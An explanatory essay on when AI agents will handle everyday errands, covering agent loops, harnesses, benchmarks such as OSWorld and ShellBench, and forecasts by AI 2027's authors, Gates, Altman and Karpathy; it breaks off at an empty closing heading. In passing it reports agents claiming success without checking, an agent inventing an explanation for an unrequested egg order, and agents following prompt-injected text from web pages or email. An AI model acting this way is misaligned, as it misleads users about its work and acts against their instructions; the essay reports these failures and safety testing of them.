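# When AI agents will handle everyday tasks, and whether language models can reason

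## What an agent is and what is being forecast

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Since 2023, technologists have predicted that agents would soon take over everyday tasks such as booking a trip, ordering food, filling in a form or sorting an inbox. People disagree about whether language models can reason at all. This matters to the forecasts because everyday tasks are full of small surprises, and an agent that can only repeat familiar steps will get stuck on them.

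### One errand from start to finish

People already use agents for some errands. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, from November 2026, describes Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco who uses Fo, an agent from the company Wajo, to return things she bought on Poshmark and Etsy. She used to skip such returns because they were annoying. She said that with Fo, "I got $250 back."

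Suppose a user types "Send back the blue jacket from my last order and refund my card." Software around the model takes a screenshot of the shop's website and sends it to the model, along with the instruction and a list of available actions. The model replies with text that includes a tool call, a request for one action in a fixed format, such as a click at a given point on the screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who want Claude models to operate a computer, lists 17 such actions, including typing, scrolling and zooming in on small print.

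The surrounding software performs the click, since the model cannot, then takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with the next tool call. The orders page opens, then the jacket's page, then a form with a menu of reasons for the return. This cycle, called the agent loop, stops when the model replies without requesting an action, and that last reply is the report to the user. It also stops after a set number of rounds (ten in Anthropic's sample code), so that a stuck agent does not run up costs indefinitely.

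A careful agent asks the user for confirmation before it submits the return. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind an early web agent named Operator, describes training the model to seek confirmation before it submits an order or sends an email. A model can request several actions in a single reply, and together they might fill in the form and submit it, so Anthropic tells developers to check with the human before each action runs.

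The agent's final report can be false. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. In the jacket example, the submit button might do nothing because the form still lacks a reason, and the user would find out only after the deadline. An exercise in OpenAI's current developer guide guards against this problem. The model has to open a panel on a fictional parcel pickup page and report a locker number and a pickup code. The program allows only screenshots and a left click on that panel. Before printing a success message, the program checks the page to see whether the panel is open, regardless of what the model reported.

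### The model and the software around it

The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and limits. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, gives the common shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness. Without a harness, the model answers one prompt and stops, keeping nothing from one call to the next.

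Memory therefore comes from the harness too. Short-term memory is whatever the harness includes in the model's input during a single run, such as the instruction, earlier tool calls and screenshots of the return form. Long-term memory consists of notes that the harness stores elsewhere and adds to the input when relevant, such as a note that this user wants refunds on a card, never as store credit. Hugging Face points out that two products with the same model can behave quite differently for this reason. A test result for an agent is a result for the model and harness together.

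An agent may use a plain language model or a reasoning model, which developers train to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Say the shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, the jacket arrived on 12 November and today is 5 December. Asked whether the jacket can still be returned, a plain model may output "yes" straight away. A reasoning model first writes that 30 days from 12 November is 12 December, that 5 December is earlier, and that the return is still open. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, compares the plain model to an engine and the reasoning model to a beefed-up engine that is more powerful and more expensive to run. OpenAI's 2025 agent already wrote a chain of thought between looking at the screen and acting.

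Definitions of "agent" vary. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A few weeks later, Willison noted a looser definition in OpenAI's press material, a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user." An old-fashioned email filter arguably meets the looser definition. Without a fixed definition, a forecast about agents can come true just because people start calling other software agents.

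### Four claims inside one forecast

Somebody who says that agents will handle everyday tasks may be making any of these claims:

1. Ability: an agent can do the task once.
2. Reliability: it does the task nearly every time.
3. Safe access: people may safely give it the accounts, money and information that the task requires.
4. Use: people actually hand the task over.

A single success, which a demonstration can easily provide, is enough to show that an agent can do a task, but showing that it is reliable takes repeated attempts. When OpenAI introduced its agent in January 2025, it published a table of how often the agent succeeded in ten attempts at various tasks. The agent added a shopping list to the to-do app Todoist all ten times, but found a suitable Seattle townhouse on the property site Redfin only three times. It found a London concert hall eight times when the prompt spelled out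 the hours and pointed to the website's filters, and three times when it did not. Ten attempts is a small sample and the model is now old, but the table illustrates the gap between ability and reliability well. The agent completed every task in it at least once, yet a person would want to delegate only a few of them.

The gap remains in more recent figures. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports on ShellBench, a test that the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners launched on 24 November 2026. Each of its 100 tasks, such as reconciling expenses or booking venues, comes with a messy collection of emails, receipts and outdated records. Researchers ran twelve models in five harnesses. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finished 62.5% of the tasks.

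An average like that could describe either an agent that always completes the same 62 or 63 tasks and always fails the rest, or one that completes each task five times in eight. A user could learn to work with the first agent but would find the second maddening. To tell them apart, researchers use pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts.

Safe access is separate from both. An agent that returns a jacket needs the user's login at the shop and perhaps the user's email, where the receipt is. Some of the text it reads there comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows such text even against the user's instructions. An agent could therefore be excellent at returns and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised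 with an inbox. Bhatia (2026) takes roughly this position in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, having let the agent Instinct manage email and track flights and found it extremely useful but still worried about privacy.

Wajo tried to measure completion and safety on the same runs. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulated world of businesses with websites, inboxes and phone lines, in which some errands contain a trap. An agent keeps the user's trust if nothing happens that the user did not agree to. Each trap has a matching case in which going ahead is correct, so an agent gains nothing by refusing everything. Wajo's agent, Fo, completed 71% of its errands and kept the user's trust in 94% of the trap runs. On the errands and traps given to both agents, OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with the same access, completed 42% of the errands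 and kept the user's trust in 74% of the trap runs. Wajo was testing its own product in a world it had built, so Fo's lead over OpenClaw deserves some suspicion. The 94% also covers only runs with traps, and the rate of harm in ordinary life would depend on how often real errands contain one. Still, Wajo was right to report completion and safety separately. ShellBench does something similar, and across all its models 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check.

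The usual safeguard is the user's approval, which works only if the user reads what is on the screen. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, recounts how an investor, Matt Smith, received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. The agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart, and Smith checked out.

The last of these is use, which depends on ability, reliability and safety, but also on price, habit and whether shops allow agents. Suppose somebody predicted in January 2025 that by the end of 2026 ChatGPT would shop for its users and pay from its own wallet. The prediction was right about ability. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced such a wallet on 13 November for the company's personal agents, which it calls dots. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what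 a dot may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts. For purchases, the user also has to review the items and the total and approve the payment, for example with a fingerprint.

As a prediction about use, it was wrong. The wallet opened only to subscribers of the paid Pro plan in the United States, while 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Even if everyone in the country had subscribed, they would have made up less than a third of ChatGPT's weekly users. Some obstacles are also outside OpenAI's control. Steele (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers ban agents from their sites. Both the forecaster and a sceptic could therefore reasonably claim that the situation in November 2026 supported their view.

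### Three questions about reasoning

"Can language models reason?" also combines several questions. One is whether they solve multi-step problems correctly. Working out the jacket's deadline is a small example, and a test with many such problems and known answers settles the question for that kind of problem.

Another question is whether a model gets its answers by a method that also works on new problems. Its training text might have included thousands of 30-day return windows, so it could reproduce the pattern without any general way of counting days. To find out, a tester can change the problem so that the shop counts working days, starts from the date of dispatch, or uses an invented calendar. If the success rate collapses, the model was relying more on familiar patterns than on a general method. This matters for errands because each shop's website is a bit different. OpenAI reported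 in 2025 that its agent struggled with interfaces that were rare in its training, and it succeeded in four of ten attempts at a formatting exercise in an online text editor.

A chain of thought is of limited help with this question, because it is text that the model produces, and a tidy derivation does not prove that the model reached its answer that way. Explanations given afterward are even weaker evidence. When Smith asked about the eggs, the agent first found no note that explained the number, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on the list, although the list had no such line.

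The last question is whether any of this is thinking in the human sense. Two philosophers could agree on every test score, original and altered, and still disagree here, because one holds that thinking requires understanding or consciousness and the other holds that a sufficiently general problem-solving process is enough. Someone who just wants an agent to obtain a refund can ignore this dispute. But it often comes up in arguments about the other two questions, when people cite a wrong answer as proof that models do not think, or a right one as proof that they do. Neither inference works without a premise about what thinking is.

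### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is checkable if people who disagree about it today would have to agree later on whether it came true. It needs a date, a measure, a threshold on that measure, and a resolution criterion. The measure might be a success rate on a particular test, the share of adults who use agents, or a time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate such as 50%. The resolution criterion is a rule fixed in advance that decides the outcome, including what happens if the test disappears or its makers change it.

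"AI agents will soon handle everyday tasks" has none of these. Here is one way to repair it:

> By 31 December 2027, an agent that the public can buy or download will complete at least 90 of the 100 tasks in the 24 November 2026 version of ShellBench, succeeding in all five separate attempts at each of those tasks.

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, which excludes the email filter. The forecast resolves according to the OpenClaw Foundation's published results. If the foundation has published no results of this kind by the date, the forecast resolves according to the results of the first independent group to run the same tasks, provided that the group reports within six months. Otherwise the forecast is void.

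The repaired forecast is narrower than the slogan. Someone who believes the slogan may object that the forecast leaves out what they meant, but it is narrow partly so that they have to say what they meant. It covers ability and reliability but not safe access, which would also need a ceiling on failed safety checks. Developers might also tune their agents to these hundred tasks, so the forecast could come true while agents still fail at real errands as often as before.

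It also does not cover use, which has to be measured by counting people. A companion forecast might be that, by the same date, at least 25% of adults in a nationally representative US survey will report that an agent made a purchase, booking or return for them in the past month. Many people ask a chatbot which jacket to buy, and some would tell a pollster that AI did their shopping, so the survey should ask whether the software itself placed the order or submitted the form.

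## Forecasts that personal assistants would arrive in 2025

Few forecasts about personal assistants came with a date, a measure and a threshold. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025, included all three. It describes in stages how AI might advance until it far surpasses people. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the think tank RAND's forecasting initiative. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area, though their median dates were somewhat later. The opening chapter is partly about errands, and in later chapters an AI company automates its own research.

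### The burrito prediction

In that chapter, "Stumbling Agents", companies advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants. A user can type "order me a burrito on DoorDash", a food delivery service, or have the agent add up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet. The agent checks with the user before it buys anything. These agents are more advanced than OpenAI's Operator but still "struggle to get widespread usage." Agents in general look impressive in selected examples but are unreliable, and stories of bungled tasks circulate online. The best performance costs hundreds of dollars a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore expected agents in mid-2025 to be capable, but not very reliable or widely used.

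They also predicted in the footnotes that mid-2025 agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of simple tasks on a Linux desktop, such as adding page numbers to a document. Operator scored 38%, and a typical skilled person about 70%. They predicted that the agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in Python software.

By mid-July 2025 neither number looked close. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), a post on a discussion forum, reported a best OSWorld score of 45.2%, about 20 points short of the forecast 65%. OpenAI had just announced ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, and had published several of its test results but none for OSWorld. The post's author took the omission as a sign that the new agent would also miss 65%, and suggested that such milestones might take six months to reach instead of three. If the whole scenario slipped in proportion,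 self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 instead of 2027. One of the scenario's authors replied that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August, and admitted that they had never made this clear.

According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an agent passed the OSWorld threshold on 3 October, with a score roughly level with a skilled person's. That was exactly six months after the scenario came out, so the July guess was exactly right for OSWorld. This doesn't mean that progress ran at half the predicted speed, because the figure depends on which due date one takes from two words in a chapter heading. If the forecast fell due on 31 August, the scenario allowed five months and the agent took six to arrive, which is about 80% of the predicted speed. If it fell due in mid-July, the figure is below 60%.

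The test had also changed in the meantime. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and that a tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web. The agent that passed 65% in October was therefore tested on somewhat different tasks from those Kokotajlo and colleagues had in mind in April, and they hadn't specified how to judge the forecast if the test changed. I doubt this changes the verdict that the OSWorld forecast was right about the size of the advance but expected it a little too soon. The SWE-bench forecast was less accurate. The best score was 74.5% in mid-2025 and still only 80.9% at the end of the year.

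### A grade of 65%

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that, by the end of 2025, numerical measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

The 65% is a multiplier. A value of 1 means that the world is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In effect:

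> pace = time the scenario allowed for a given advance ÷ time the advance really took

When the scenario came out, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The leading AI company in the scenario reached $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value by October. Growth that took between two and three months in the scenario took OpenAI about six months, a bit under half the scenario's pace.

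The AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions. The mean grade is 75% and the median is 84%. But seven of the predictions are about computing power, where the forecasts did well, so the group first averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories. That gives 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average. The group reasons that computing power is an input, and that people most want to know how capable AI becomes for a given amount of it. This seems right to me, and it is to the group's credit that it chose a method that lowered its own grade.

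The multiplier can be used to stretch the rest of the scenario. In *AI 2027*, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending after about 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives roughly 32 and 51 months, which puts the start in late 2027 and the end in mid-2029. This assumes that events keep moving at 0.65 times the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project did not fully believe this even at the time, and moved the dates later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

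Progress varied widely around the overall figure of 65%. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. SWE-bench scores had risen only 2.5 points by the date of the forecast, while the group had expected 13. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on whether one corrects an error in the graph published with the scenario.

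The strangest component is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's own research on AI. Its grade is low mainly because the AI Futures Project revised its estimate of how useful AI had been in early 2025. It lowered that estimate after a randomized trial by METR, an independent evaluator, found that open-source programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The scenario had been written without knowledge of this result. The group's estimate of uplift in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for April, so uplift seemed to have hardly grown in nine months, although it had grown significantly from the corrected starting point. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

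For everyday tasks, the larger problem is that the burrito passage received only a verbal grade, "seems correct." The evidence was that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and that agents had struggled to find users, though the post gives no figure for this. I think the verdict is fair, but parts of the prediction were easy. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* complained about an earlier attempt at scoring that some of the predictions were already true on the day of publication, because agents like Operator already existed. The risky part was predicting that well-advertised assistants would fail to catch on when the companies selling them were saying the opposite.

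### How the forecasts have moved since

The forecasts behind the scenario have changed repeatedly. They moved later over 2025, and then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

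In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) regraded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because they also removed expired predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The newer figure therefore excludes the OSWorld score, which was the scenario's closest numerical prediction to a forecast about everyday errands.

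The latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is the most dramatic. It was written on 10 November, and all of its authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up comes from AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this one measure.

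If software can do all office work, as this forecast predicts, it should also be very good at errands such as returning a jacket. But METR would not have been surprised by any true value between 1.3 and 3 for the overall acceleration, and 1.3 would be much less dramatic. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. They take this as a sign that events are moving faster than the model allowed for. It is also a sign that the model was not very good, and they say they reached no firm conclusion about where it went wrong. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although Lifland and colleagues urge companies and governments to do so.

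### What 421 forecasters expected

AI Digest, a publication that Lifland co-founded, collected forecasts from a larger group by asking the public where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Some had strong records, but most were fairly junior. 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years of it or less. The group was inclined to expect a lot of AI. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw a chance above 10% that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

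| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55.0%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

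The revenue row shows the latest rate of revenue, scaled up to a year. The forecasters also came within a point of the actual result on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics.

Epoch AI judged the median OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but later corrected that score to 72.6%, which doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The forecasters expected a rise of 35.5 points and got 48.1. I think the forecast was decent but clearly too cautious. Some of the more cautious forecasters had argued that the test required skill with images, which language models lacked. But an agent can do much of OSWorld with typed commands, without looking at the screen, which few people seem to have known at the start of 2025. The optimists, who had treated the test as an engineering problem that more work would solve, were closer.

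A smaller group of 12 did better on the same question at the forecasting site Metaculus. Their latest estimate for *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* is 71.9%, less than a point from the result. But Metaculus lets people revise their forecasts as news comes in, and a late estimate is much easier to get right than a forecast made in January.

The survey's revenue forecast was too low by a factor of nearly two, partly because its $4.7 billion starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue for August 2024 and was already out of date. Using better figures, Epoch AI puts the starting point at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters who explained their reasoning had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still more than a third too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

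The forecasters were also overconfident about revenue. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For OSWorld, 85.8% of these ranges contained it, but for revenue only 57.7% did. The gap is large, although such percentages are limited evidence because every range for a question is checked against the same outcome and people tend to make similar errors.

Test scores seem easier to forecast than how much people will use AI. Scores have a past trend to extend, they cannot exceed 100%, and developers work directly to raise them. Revenue has no ceiling and depends on what millions of customers decide. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extend.

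Revenue is a poor measure of whether people hand over their errands, because it includes what programmers pay for coding tools and what people pay to chat. In 2025 AI companies earned almost twice what this rather enthusiastic group expected, yet personal assistants failed to catch on. A forecaster who measured use by revenue would have concluded that assistants were ahead of schedule. Use is not impossible to forecast, since Kokotajlo and colleagues came close on OpenAI's revenue and were also right that assistants would struggle. They are a small team and may have been lucky, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of them, Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo, finished 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey.

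Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030, however, scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The date someone gives for human-level AI is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust their forecasts about next year's agents.

### Gates and Altman

The best-known forecasts about assistants came from current and former heads of large technology companies, and they are much looser. In November 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote in *AI is about to completely change how you use computers* that within five years "you won't have to use different apps for different tasks." People would instead tell a device what they wanted in everyday language.

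That forecast runs until November 2028, so it is too early to judge. It may be hard to judge even then, because "won't have to" describes what the software allows, not what people do with it. On a literal reading, someone who could leave a whole trip to an agent but opens the airline's app out of habit does not count against Gates. Yet most readers of the essay probably pictured people who had stopped opening the app.

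In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and make a material difference to what companies produce (quoted a year later by the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*). Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said soon afterward that in 2025 ChatGPT would go from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

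Newport says none of this happened. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, but in one case Newport describes, it spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate site. Newport argues that nothing comparable to the coding agents Claude Code and Codex appeared for other kinds of work.

That verdict is fair for Weil's errands. The agent could do some of them, but not dependably enough for people to adopt it widely. It is too harsh on Altman, who said only that "the first" agents "may" join the workforce. A coding agent that takes an instruction and returns a finished change to a program has arguably done so, and by September 2025 Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year.

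It is harder to establish whether such agents materially changed what companies produced in 2025. METR's trial had found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed programmers down. When Anthropic later surveyed its own technical staff, the median answer was that AI had doubled their coding speed, but people are bad at judging their own speed, and these respondents work for the company that makes the tool. Altman never specified how much change would count as material, so his defenders and critics can each cite the evidence they prefer.

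Newport's response is to ignore predictions and look at what AI can do now. I understand the impatience, but it treats Altman's sentence the same way as forecasts with numbers attached. The OSWorld forecasts were useful because they correctly predicted that agents would get much better at simple computer tasks during 2025.

Altman discussed timing again on 23 August 2026, in a conversation with the podcaster David Senra titled *Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible*. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he had expected rapid disruption, especially among software companies, but it did not come. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He said that people keep buying from the same companies and that changing behavior is "much harder than the tech nerds realize." He concluded that "we've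 all been too ambitious on timelines."

Altman's answer does not quite retract the January 2025 forecast. Senra had asked about somebody else's prediction, that 2026 would put every business up for grabs, and as The Next Web points out, Altman did not say which of OpenAI's own forecasts he now considers wrong. But he did offer himself as an example of someone who still scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open, even though he knows that giving it to Codex, OpenAI's agent, would be a better way to work.

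Inertia is a convenient explanation for someone who sells agents, because it places the fault with customers. In 2025 at least, many people had a simpler reason to keep doing their own errands, which was that an agent might spend fourteen minutes on a menu. But Altman also called the lack of a new way to use computers "mostly a product failure", and compared today's AI to smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the parts existed but nobody had put them together well. In the fuller Chinese translation, Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), he adds that he now feels held back by how little an AI knows about his situation. This matters for personal assistants because an agent that does not know which emails its user dreads, or why, cannot do much to relieve them of the inbox, however intelligent the model is.

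### Forecasts that are still open

Several forecasts for 2027 and later have yet to come due. The earliest is Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, tries to make it falsifiable, and judges it unlikely to come true. That judgment predates METR's November estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up.

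| Forecaster | What should happen | By when | Condition to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | The company's own descriptions, which Redwood Research tries to make precise |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher ("likely") | End of 2027 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work (35–65%) | Before 2028 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks |
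| Gates | No need for separate apps | November 2028 | None stated |
| AI Digest's 2025 forecasters | Human-level machine intelligence (median) | 2030 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |

All of these forecasts have dates, but their conditions are weaker than they look. One depends on what a company "would rather" do if given a choice that it may never face. AI companies are unlikely to dismiss their whole research staff to test a forecast, so outsiders will have to rely on surveys and on estimates like METR's. Sources also describe the condition in the last row differently. Epoch AI quotes it as covering every task, which seems to include physical work, whereas the AI Futures Project gives it as every *cognitive* task. An AI that could do all of a household's paperwork but none of its plumbing would meet only the AI Futures Project's version.

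Such forecasts can also become outdated long before the dates they predict. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. By November, he and the other forecasters expected an AI that replaces researchers as well as programmers to arrive in 2027. These probabilities are therefore best quoted with their dates.

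Gates's forecast is the only one that is mainly about everyday tasks and the only one without a stated test. A forecaster could improve on it by borrowing a task from *hurtling through 2026*, which reviews a set of predictions for this year. One prediction concerns an agent organizing a child's birthday party with about 20 guests. The agent has to find a time that suits the guests of honor, write the invitation, track replies, and order food, a cake and themed decorations, all within a budget and taking into account what the guests can eat. To turn this into a forecast for the end of 2027, someone would have to specify the number of parties, the share that must succeed, how much the parents may help, and who judges the results.

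## Forecasts of a slower arrival

The industry had called 2025 the year of agents, but in October Andrej Karpathy proposed "the decade of agents" instead. Karpathy helped found OpenAI and led work on self-driving cars at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said the industry was over-predicting. He used the coding agents Claude and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive, but did not think they could do the work of an employee.

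### Interns and loops

Karpathy thinks of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire." In October 2025 he asked Patel, who has staff, when he would rather give their work to Claude or Codex. Karpathy's own answer was that Patel did not yet prefer the agents for any of it "because they just don't work."

Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before hearing this, and noticed that Karpathy meant something different by "agent". Willison's definition requires only a loop with tools and a goal, so Claude Code meets it however much supervision it needs. The two programmers could therefore agree on everything Claude Code did in 2025 and still disagree about whether that was the year of agents.

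The dispute is only partly about definitions. Sam Altman had written that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, using the word in a sense close to Karpathy's, so the two did expect different things. The "year of agents" slogan has also been moved to a later year. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), an investment firm's account of a conference where Karpathy was a guest, reports that Sonya Huang declared 2026 the year of agents.

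Most errands require less skill than an intern's job. Many people would let software return a jacket even if it couldn't do other office work, so a good errand agent could arrive years before the intern-level agent Karpathy describes. His ten-year estimate is also a rough guess. He has watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years, considers the remaining problems difficult but solvable, and said that "it just feels like a decade to me."

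### The missing abilities

Karpathy said agents lacked, among other things, memory, the ability to learn on the job, and skill with images and screens. They also lacked consistent reliability, according to his argument about self-driving cars.

Learning on the job matters for errands that recur. Someone who handles a family's returns soon learns which shop rejects a form without a photo, and gets quicker. A language model normally finishes its training before anyone uses it, and doing an errand doesn't change the model itself. Karpathy compares the text a model is working from to working memory. He said that people seem to absorb some of the day's events into their brains during sleep, and that language models have no equivalent. Patel (2025) illustrates the problem with a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt. After a mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes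 instructions for the next one, but no child would learn to play from written instructions alone.

In 2026, agents still had not clearly learned to get better at unfamiliar tasks through experience on the job. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an agent will fail half as often at such tasks after working for customers for a month, while still running on the same model. Since this was a prediction for the following year, it had presumably not happened yet.

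Lasting memory is an easier problem, because an errand often needs only a fact, such as a shoe size or a frequent-flyer number. Karpathy complained that you can't tell a model something and have it remember. Harnesses now work around this by storing notes, but these work less well when they leave out the reason for a preference. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session omitted the reason for it. Similarly, if an agent's note reads "no morning flights" but omits that the user avoids them only because of the school run, the agent could still rule them out in August, when there is no school.

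Agents have improved most at handling screens. Errands involve seat maps, date pickers and pop-up windows designed for human eyes. In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on a project called Universe, in which an agent operated web pages by keyboard and mouse. The project came far too early, because an agent that clicks more or less at random hardly ever completes anything and so gets almost no feedback to learn from. Today's agents start from a language model that has already learned a lot about what forms are for.

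His remark that agents "can't do computer use" was too strong even in October 2025. Earlier that month, an agent had roughly matched a skilled person on OSWorld's simple desktop tasks. Agents are still unreliable on messier work, such as the errands in ShellBench.

### The march of nines

Karpathy expects slow progress mainly because of what he has seen with self-driving cars. In about 2014 a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, gave him a ride around Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. He thought the technology was nearly ready. More than a decade later he still did not consider it finished, because Waymo had few cars and most people needed a driving license.

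Karpathy calls what happens in between a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine means cutting failures by a factor of ten, and he says each takes about the same work. This is plausible because the common failures are fixed first, and a single fix for one of them helps in many situations. Later failures are rarer and less alike. In his five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines.

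At that pace, cutting the failure rate tenfold takes roughly two years, so an agent that now succeeds at 90% of errands would need about four more years to reach 99.9%. Someone who delegates three errands a week would then see one failure every six years instead of one every three weeks.

But this is one engineer's impression of one product, and Karpathy was not sure how many nines there had been. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, it doesn't have to take the same amount of time, because a company can put more people and computing power into the next one or use AI to do some of the work.

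Patel raised two further objections in the interview: self-driving car engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, much of which a language model already has, and another copy of an agent costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed that software is "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", but doubted that models adapt to new situations as easily as Patel suggested.

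How reliably an agent must complete an errand also depends on how serious a failure would be. Karpathy said that the gap between demonstration and product is widest where mistakes have very serious consequences. People might need 99.9% reliability for a tax return, but few need it for a burrito order.

Human supervision can make up for an agent's lack of reliability. Waymo has staff who can help its cars remotely, and Karpathy remarked that the company had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them." With an agent that runs errands, the supervisor is usually the customer, who has to check the cart before paying. This makes agents usable sooner, but it leaves the customer with part of the errand.

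### What Karpathy has said since

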